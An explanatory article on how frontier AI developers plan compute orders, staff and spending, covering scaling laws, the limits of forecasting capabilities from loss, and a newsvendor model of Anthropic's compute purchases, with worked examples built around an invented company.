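# How frontier AI developers plan growth in compute, staff and spending

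## What a frontier developer has to plan

A frontier developer is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which is part of the rocket company SpaceX. Like any large business, they plan their production, staff and spending. Planning is difficult because they have to order computing capacity a year or more before they can use it, when nobody knows how good the next models will be or what customers will pay for them.

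Most of the money goes on that capacity, which the industry calls compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion, or 70%, on compute. Those figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI treats them as somewhat speculative. The figures are firmer for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent 57% of its total on compute and 15% on staff, while Z.ai spent 62% on compute and 23% on staff.

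### Compute and its units

The smallest unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. The think tank IFP gives an estimate of 21 billion petaFLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations, so the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An iPhone 12, at 11 trillion operations a second, would need more than 60,000 years to perform that many.

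Operations measure work done. Analysts describe a stock of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of AI computation that one Nvidia H100 chip can do at its rated speed. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), that speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

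Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of it in the main phase of training, and turned operations into dollars like this:

Cost = operations ÷ (rated operations per second × share achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

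A training run the size of GPT-4's needs about 24 million chip-hours and costs $47 million if the chips are rated at 989 trillion operations a second (the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers), achieve 25% of that speed and cost $2 an hour. The same run costs $79 million at 15% and $34 million at 35%, so this one uncertain input can more than double the estimate.

Data-centre contracts and company announcements usually give capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. These figures are easy to misread because a gigawatt can refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI distinguishes between the two when it estimates power use. The amount of computation per gigawatt also depends on the chips. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 put a gigawatt of computing equipment at roughly 945,000 H100-equivalents for a typical mix of Nvidia chips and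 754,000 for Trainium2.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. An Epoch AI model spreads that cost over the life of the equipment and adds running costs, giving a total of about $8.5 billion a year for a large cloud company that owns the site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an off-the-cuff estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year in February 2026.

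Developers use compute for inference and R&D. Inference means running a finished model, mostly to answer customers. R&D covers everything that goes into making models, from experiments and data generation to the final training run, which produces the model customers use. People often say "training" when they mean all of R&D, but Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

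### Developers that rent and developers inside larger firms

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies that own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI sit inside larger firms that own very large numbers of chips and allocate some of them to the AI division. At the end of 2025, the five developers' computing capacity ranged from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

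An independent developer has to persuade suppliers and investors, while a division of a larger company has to compete for chips with the company's other businesses. Google could rent the same chips to cloud customers, and Meta could use them to choose which ads and posts to show users. Google said that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work, including the Gemini models that the cloud business sells, took between a third and two-thirds of Google's total.

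The distinction between AI developers and data centre operators is becoming less clear. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceXAI.

### The planning loop

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes the business as a cycle in which compute supports research, research improves the models, better models bring in customers, and their payments buy more compute. As evidence, Friar (2026) reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both grew roughly tenfold, but this doesn't establish that the compute caused the revenue, because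 a company with fast-growing sales will also order more chips.

At almost every point in the cycle, the developer commits before it has the facts. It starts by guessing how capable a model will be. Researchers fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, and extrapolate them to a run larger than any they have tried. But nobody can tell from the predicted error which tasks the model will do well.

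Demand is even harder to predict. Amodei told Patel that he expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another one or two years to follow, possibly as many as five. Anthropic's planners still need a revenue forecast, even though the product doesn't exist yet.

Developers use that figure to decide how much capacity to order. The lead time between ordering capacity and being able to use it is a year or two, according to Amodei. The order fixes the total capacity but leaves open how much will serve customers and how much will go to research.

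Then the developer has to find the money. Friar wrote that OpenAI commits capital in tranches as demand appears, and prefers partnering to owning. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), the evidence it uses includes user growth, commitments from business customers, revenue, and how much of its existing capacity is in use. Nearly all of this evidence concerns models already on sale, but the new capacity will mostly run their successors.

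Developers hire staff while they acquire compute. A researcher recruited to work with next year's chips has to start early enough to learn the code and prepare experiments, so the developer begins paying the salary before the chips arrive.

In training, teams test ideas at small scale, choose a design, and commit to it for the final run without knowing whether the gains will hold at full size. Some of the models they train are never released. When one is, the developer sets its price and safeguards based on little more than test results. The developer may later change the price sharply, as OpenAI did on July 30, 2026, when it cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. A cut of that size changes how much revenue each chip brings in, long after the developer committed to the chips.

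A developer doesn't know how well its compute order matched demand until revenue comes in. In Amodei's made-up example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If fewer customers come, the developer shifts idle serving capacity to research, so it trains stronger models but loses money. If more come, less compute is left for research and profit rises. In his account, profit in a given year mostly means that the developer underestimated demand.

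By then the developer has already placed its next order, which is usually bigger. In Amodei's other example, a model costs $1 billion to train and, a year later, earns $4 billion while costing $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses heavily, because in the same year it spends $10 billion training the successor. Patel objected that the developer has to train a successor, because if it stopped, it would keep its margins for a couple of months and then lose them to a rival with a better model. Amodei answered that the growth in training costs must level off eventually, if only because the economy will run out of money to pay for it.

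### Two years at an invented company

Four financial terms recur in this planning, and a simple example makes them easier to follow. Suppose a developer called Larch rents nearly all its compute and starts Year 1 with $3 billion in the bank. Its monthly revenue rises in equal steps from $100 million in January to $300 million in December, for a total of $2.4 billion that year.

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, typically by multiplying the latest month by twelve, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted of Anthropic's announcements. In December, Larch can therefore announce a run-rate of $3.6 billion, 50% more than it took in over the year. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was a little over $11.5 billion, or about $46 billion when multiplied by four, while its run-rate was above $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's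 revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

Larch's lead time is one year, so in January of Year 1 it has to order compute for Year 2. Management expects revenue to triple to $7.2 billion and signs a take-or-pay contract for $5 billion of compute, which means Larch pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

Larch also buys a few servers. That is capital expenditure, money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Rent doesn't count, so two developers using the same number of chips can report very different capital expenditure. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, and when it is negative people call it cash burn.

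In Year 2 a rival brings out a cheaper model, and Larch's revenue doubles instead of tripling.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2, planned | Year 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Compute rent | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Staff and other running costs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cash from operations | −0.2 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| Capital expenditure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free cash flow | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
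| Cash at year end | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Larch's sales doubled, but it nearly ran out of money, even though it had plenty of chips. If each dollar of serving compute supports three dollars of revenue, Larch planned to use $2.4 billion of its compute for customers and $2.6 billion for research, but ended up using $1.6 billion for customers and $3.4 billion for research. If revenue had reached $9 billion, free cash flow would have been $2.3 billion and research compute would have shrunk to $2 billion.

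Larch also had to order its Year 3 compute in January of Year 2, just after its monthly sales had tripled and before the rival appeared. It now has to go to investors with that bill still to pay and $600 million in the bank. If monthly sales rose evenly to $500 million by December, it can advertise a run-rate of $6 billion.

Anthropic has the same mismatch on a much larger scale. It disclosed at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases in its S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. It must pay for much of that even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Including leases and later deals, the total had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9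 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic is far from Larch's predicament, though. It had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

### Why the plans matter for safety

Orders for computing capacity help determine how fast AI can improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the growth of compute as the "key physical trend driving frontier AI progress". Progress is only loosely tied to compute, since developers can keep finding better methods with the chips they have. But an order placed this year largely determines how big an experiment or training run a developer can attempt in one or two years, and so how long everyone else has to prepare for the result.

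The plans also affect how easily a company can afford to delay a model. If Larch holds back a new model for six weeks to fix a safety problem, its older models go on earning, but it loses the sales the new model would have brought in. It still owes rent on its $5 billion contract, at $96 million a week. Over six weeks that comes to about $580 million, nearly all the cash it has left at the end of Year 2. A company that was counting on the new model's sales to pay the rent will find it hard to wait.

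Safety research draws on the same chips and payroll as everything else a developer does. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety against commercial pressure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). At Larch, safety research comes under pressure whether the sales forecast is too low or too high. If customers buy more than expected, less compute is left for research, and safety experiments compete for it with work on the next model. If they buy less, Larch has spare chips but hardly any money to hire the people who would use them.

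## Predicting what a larger training run will achieve

A developer can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so it can't build several designs at full scale and keep the best. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for estimating the best settings in advance. Researchers do this by training many small models, measuring their errors and extrapolating to the larger size.

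### Loss and what it costs to reduce

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers measure its error as loss. Using text held back from training, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

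Hoffmann and colleagues described loss with this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Researchers choose the constants E, A, B, a and b to fit the results of runs they have already finished.

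Raising N or D costs compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. To predict one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six per parameter per token:

C = 6ND

C is the run's compute, in operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number used.

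With C fixed, a bigger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the first formula and minimizing L shows that the best split is where aA/Nᵃ equals bB/Dᵇ. At that point, a 1% increase in model size would reduce loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. As the compute budget grows, the best N rises in proportion to C^(b/(a + b)) and the best D in proportion to C^(a/(a + b)). If a and b are about equal, both rise roughly with the square root of compute.

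### Why the first two laws gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make their models larger. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large, they calculated, and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Amodei guided the project, and Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

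Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. With all three methods, they concluded that model size and training data should increase in roughly equal proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than if the run had been designed to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this biased the fit towards bigger models. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the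 trend bends slightly at larger scale.

To test their advice, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The result was clear, though the team acknowledged that it was only one comparison at large scale.

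Following the wrong scaling law wasted compute, and larger runs wasted a greater share of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Hoffmann's advice reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Researchers often reduce Hoffmann's result to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The formula for training compute, C = 6ND, then becomes C = 120N². For a run of 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times GPT-4's, N is the square root of 10²⁶/120, or about 0.9 trillion parameters, and D is about 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's own projections are close to this, at 1 trillion parameters and 21.2 trillion tokens for 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. Ten times the compute multiplies both numbers by the square root of ten,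 about 3.2.

The table below shows the cost of three such runs, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour and chips that achieve 25% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed. It uses 0.3 for both a and b for illustration.

| | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, half-size model | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.91 trillion | 0.46 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 37 trillion | 58 trillion |
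| Training cost | $225 million | $225 million | $2.25 billion |
| Loss above the floor E (first run = 100) | 100 | 102 | 71 |
| Compute per token served (first run = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Spending an extra $2 billion cuts the avoidable part of the loss by 29% but leaves the floor unchanged. In Kaplan's fit, which has no floor, ten times the compute lowers total loss by about 11%. The bigger model also needs 3.2 times as much compute for every token it serves.

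Developers often ignore the rule of thumb because smaller models are cheaper to run. Halving the model and doubling the text raises avoidable loss by only 2% but halves the compute needed for each answer. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately train smaller models on far more text to make them cheaper to run. A planner therefore needs some idea of customer demand to choose the model's size.

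### From small runs to a decision

The team starts with a recipe, which consists of a model design, a mix of training text, and rules for setting the learning rate and other training settings at each model size. It then uses the recipe to train a series of small models of increasing size. If the target is 10²⁶ operations, a run a thousandth of that size costs about $225,000 at the prices above, so the team can afford many such runs and can compare different recipes.

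Next the team fits a formula to the small runs and checks it against larger runs that it left out of the fit. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives a small-scale example. The researchers fitted a formula to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, then trained a model with eight times as much compute as the largest of those runs. Its loss matched the predicted curve.

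Researchers are still improving the formulas. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to the 221 runs in Hoffmann's data on models of up to 4 billion parameters, then uses them to predict the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a formula that lets the trend bend. In *Skaling* (2026), a revised formula predicted the 112 most expensive runs in another collection with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error from Hoffmann's formula. Hoffmann's formula was off by 3.47% near the best ratio of text to model size, where a planner is most likely to use it.

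These small errors matter because loss changes very slowly with compute. With Kaplan's exponent, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 22% more compute, and a 3.47% difference to nearly double the compute. A forecast with the larger error could therefore be off by almost as much as the developer would gain from doubling its compute.

The team then extends each recipe's curve to the full budget. A recipe that does worse in small runs can still do best at that scale if its loss falls faster as compute grows. The curve doesn't show how low the loss must be for a model to be worth its price, so management has to judge that by comparing the predicted gain with other uses for the same chips and with waiting.

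Waiting to train can greatly increase what a developer gets from the same compute, because recipes improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as compute-efficient overall, close to a doubling every year. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations and scored models on fairly easy tests, so the rate for frontier models may differ. Their result also means that scaling laws go out of date, because the constants depend on the training text. A team that changes the text needs a new ladder of small training runs.

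If the developer goes ahead with the run, it can compare the actual loss with the predicted curve. A loss well above the prediction suggests that something has gone wrong in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the classic public example of predicting a larger training run's results. OpenAI fitted a curve to results from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. At prices that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $47 million, the largest of those runs would have cost about $4,700. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which was excluded from the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, so the team could use it to check that training was on course, but not to decide whether to start.

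OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method needs problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero gives nothing to extrapolate from.

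Developers have published little of this kind since. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes using loss as a measure for setting limits on capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the new models. The chart doesn't test scaling laws, though, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better training recipes.

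### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve their models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The loss formulas don't cover this stage. The compute used for it grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

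Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour's work by one chip, looking for a law that does. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training. Because a pass rate can't go above 100%, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

Pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

At the midpoint, a run has achieved half of its possible gain. With a steepness of 2, roughly what the team found for its preferred recipe, a run achieves 80% of the gain at twice the midpoint compute and 94% at four times. After that, more compute adds very little, and the developer needs a better recipe or a bigger model to improve much further.

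In the main test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. On a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. The ceiling on the pass rate depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the margin of ±0.02 that the team estimated from three repeated runs. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones, so a developer that picks the early leader can end up with a worse recipe.

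This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI made with GPT-4. Khatri and colleagues could forecast the result at 100,000 GPU-hours only after completing half of that training, and they were predicting the rest of the same run. A developer can use such a curve to drop a weak training recipe or stop a run that has nearly reached its performance ceiling, but it is little help in deciding how many chips to order for next year.

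The results of reinforcement learning also depend heavily on the starting model. The larger model in the study surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Planners would therefore like one scaling law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining laws ignore what comes later, while reinforcement-learning laws take the pretrained model as given. The paper studies the two stages together in chess, using models pretrained on human play and then improved with reinforcement learning. It is not yet known whether its results carry over to language models.

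Developers are better at predicting how to set up a larger run than what it will achieve. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute. Earlier researchers had struggled to predict the reward because it doesn't rise smoothly.

### From loss to tasks

A lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model will do more of the work customers pay for. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance worsened as loss fell, improved and then worsened, stayed flat and then jumped, or showed no trend, or the scores were too noisy to use.

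Even the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a result. On a question-answering test called CoQA, one training dataset looked better when the team measured loss on web text, and another looked better when the team used computer code. The team also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On three of them, the two groups' scores followed different patterns. For example, scores on a common-sense quiz followed a clean curve for one group but went up and down for the other.

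The 39% doesn't measure how often frontier developers' forecasts succeed. One of the two groups used models of at most 1 billion parameters, and small models often score close to chance, which hides any trend. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better methods may solve some of these problems. A developer with larger test models and carefully chosen measures can do better, as OpenAI did on HumanEval, but it may end up forecasting the easy tasks instead of the ones it cares about.

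In 2026, several groups tried to improve predictions of how models will perform on benchmarks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* attributes part of the difficulty to averaging, since a single loss figure doesn't show which tokens a model has learned to predict. It instead uses a neural network that takes in the losses on individual tokens, and this beat a standard curve-fitting method by 44% in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* deals with benchmarks on which small models score zero. The researchers give the models hints, measure how scores change with compute and the amount of help, and use the combined trend to predict how a larger model will do without hints.

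According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss tracks capability across changes in model size and design as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Developers rarely keep the data the same from one generation to the next, since better data is one of their main sources of progress.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones scored higher on an index of many benchmarks, by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the pace at which the best open models improved, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for closed models such as OpenAI's.

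OpenAI's history points the same way, because a planner who judged its models by loss alone would have seen hardly any reason for its revenue growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's chart as showing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew about tenfold over much of that time.

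Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Planners have a broader question, which *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) frames as what performance a developer can expect, with high probability, from a given pretraining budget once all later training is done. Models trained with similar compute differ widely on tasks such as reasoning, so the forecast should be a range.

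### Skills, sales and risks

A developer could forecast loss perfectly and still not know which skills a model will have. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The GPT-4 report had already said that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict". On one test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

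Even if a developer can predict what a model will be able to do, it may not know how much customers will pay for it. Suppose a customer wants an AI agent to do a job with ten steps, and an error in any step ruins the job. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 35% of jobs, and the customer may not want it at all. At 99%, it finishes about 90%. A modest improvement on a test of single steps can therefore make a product worth selling, while an equally large improvement elsewhere can leave sales unchanged. The developer also has to guess what its rivals will charge when the model goes on sale, because training experiments can't predict that.

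Loss is a poor guide to risk as well. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gopher and Chinchilla each write 25,000 passages without a prompt, the toxicity scores were almost the same, although Chinchilla had the lower loss. More dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, are as hard to forecast as other skills. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that accurate predictions of future capabilities were important for safety, and that it planned to record predictions before large training runs. Without such predictions, a developer has to test for dangerous skills once the model exists, when it has already spent the money and wants to start selling.

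## Deciding how much computing capacity to order

With forecasts this uncertain, a developer can easily order too few chips and have to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. It can also easily order too many and pay rent on machines that bring in no revenue, which can bankrupt it if the excess is large enough.

Dario Amodei gave an unusually detailed account of how Anthropic decides how much compute to buy in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more if it expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so Patel thought Anthropic's caution made sense only if progress would be slower. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure when the revenue would arrive.

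### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

Anthropic began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, which had grown roughly tenfold in each of the two previous years. New capacity takes a year or two to arrive, so Amodei had to decide how much to order for the end of 2027.

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. On that forecast, the company could order $1 trillion of compute a year. Amodei put the total commitment at $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

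The table below shows both cases for two sizes of order. The shortfall is the compute bill minus revenue, added up from the start of 2028 until revenue catches up with the bill. The calculation assumes revenue keeps growing smoothly at the same rate and ignores salaries and other costs.

| Revenue growth | Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Shortfall with $1 trillion of compute a year | Shortfall with $480 billion of compute a year |
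|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | none | none |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $395 billion | $52 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $609 billion | $162 billion |

With the larger order, either mistake would cost far more than Anthropic could pay. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026 and had $131 billion of it left. The loss estimates are also optimistic, because they assume that revenue keeps multiplying. If revenue stopped growing at $250 billion, Anthropic would lose $750 billion a year until the contracts ran out.

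Amodei's example overstates the risk, though, because it sets the compute bill equal to the revenue he hopes for. That leaves no margin, so missing the forecast by 20% would ruin the company. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, it could support $1 trillion of revenue with about $480 billion of compute, and it could still cover its compute bill if revenue came to $800 billion. Fivefold growth would leave a shortfall it could cover from savings. His argument about a delay still holds, because a delay of a year would cost more than Anthropic has in the bank.

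Amodei thinks such a delay is quite possible because customers take time to adopt even very capable AI. He pointed out that COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone after scientists developed them.

He settled on an order that could support revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions. He said this was enough to capture "pretty strong upside worlds", but not continued tenfold growth. He accepted some risk of having too little compute or too much. He also thought Anthropic had more room for error than its rivals, because its margins were better and it sold mainly to businesses, whose spending is steadier than consumers'. He suspected that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet".

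Business customers may be steadier, but few have committed to stay. Kahn reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil, roughly what it earned in that quarter.

The larger technology firms can take bigger risks. In early 2026 Amazon planned capital expenditure of $200 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). These firms have large established businesses that can fund this spending, so if AI revenue came a year late, it would hurt their profits but probably wouldn't threaten their survival.

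### The newsvendor problem

Economists have a standard model for this kind of decision, called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor has to buy the day's papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Buying too few means losing sales, and any papers left over are worthless by evening. The best order depends on how much each mistake costs and how likely each level of demand is.

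For a developer, let Cu be the profit it misses when it is one dollar of compute short, and Co what it loses on a dollar of compute that nobody uses. Let F be the probability that the capacity ordered so far will be enough. The next dollar of compute then has a probability of 1 − F of finding a customer and earning Cu, and a probability of F of sitting idle and losing Co. It is worth ordering as long as the expected gain, (1 − F) × Cu, is larger than the expected loss, F × Co. The developer should stop where the two are equal:

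F = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

Anthropic's second-quarter results allow a rough estimate of F. Forlini reported that the company earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, which is about $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute before rounding. If an extra dollar of compute brought in as much revenue as the average one, Cu would be $1.08. If that dollar were completely wasted when demand fell short, Co would be $1. F would then be 1.08 ÷ 2.08, or about 0.52.

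Under those assumptions, Anthropic should order enough compute to have a 52% chance of meeting all demand, slightly more than its median forecast requires. It should therefore expect to run short almost half the time, even though compute brings in twice what it costs, so a shortage alone doesn't show that a developer planned badly.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table below shows. The costs in the middle three rows are invented. The last column is for a hypothetical planner in early 2026 who thinks Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 is equally likely to be above or below $250 billion, with a 10% chance of more than $1 trillion. The planner's forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

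| Assumption | Cu | Co | Chance of meeting all demand | Revenue to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute | $1.08 | $1.00 | 52% | $260 billion |
| $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute | $0.70 | $1.00 | 41% | $200 billion |
| $2.08, and each idle dollar costs another $1 in emergency borrowing | $1.08 | $2.00 | 35% | $170 billion |
| $2.08, and each missing dollar costs another $1 in lost customers or delayed research | $2.08 | $1.00 | 68% | $410 billion |
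| $2.08, and researchers get 40 cents of value from each idle dollar | $1.08 | $0.60 | 64% | $370 billion |
| $5 of revenue per dollar of compute | $4.00 | $1.00 | 80% | $620 billion |

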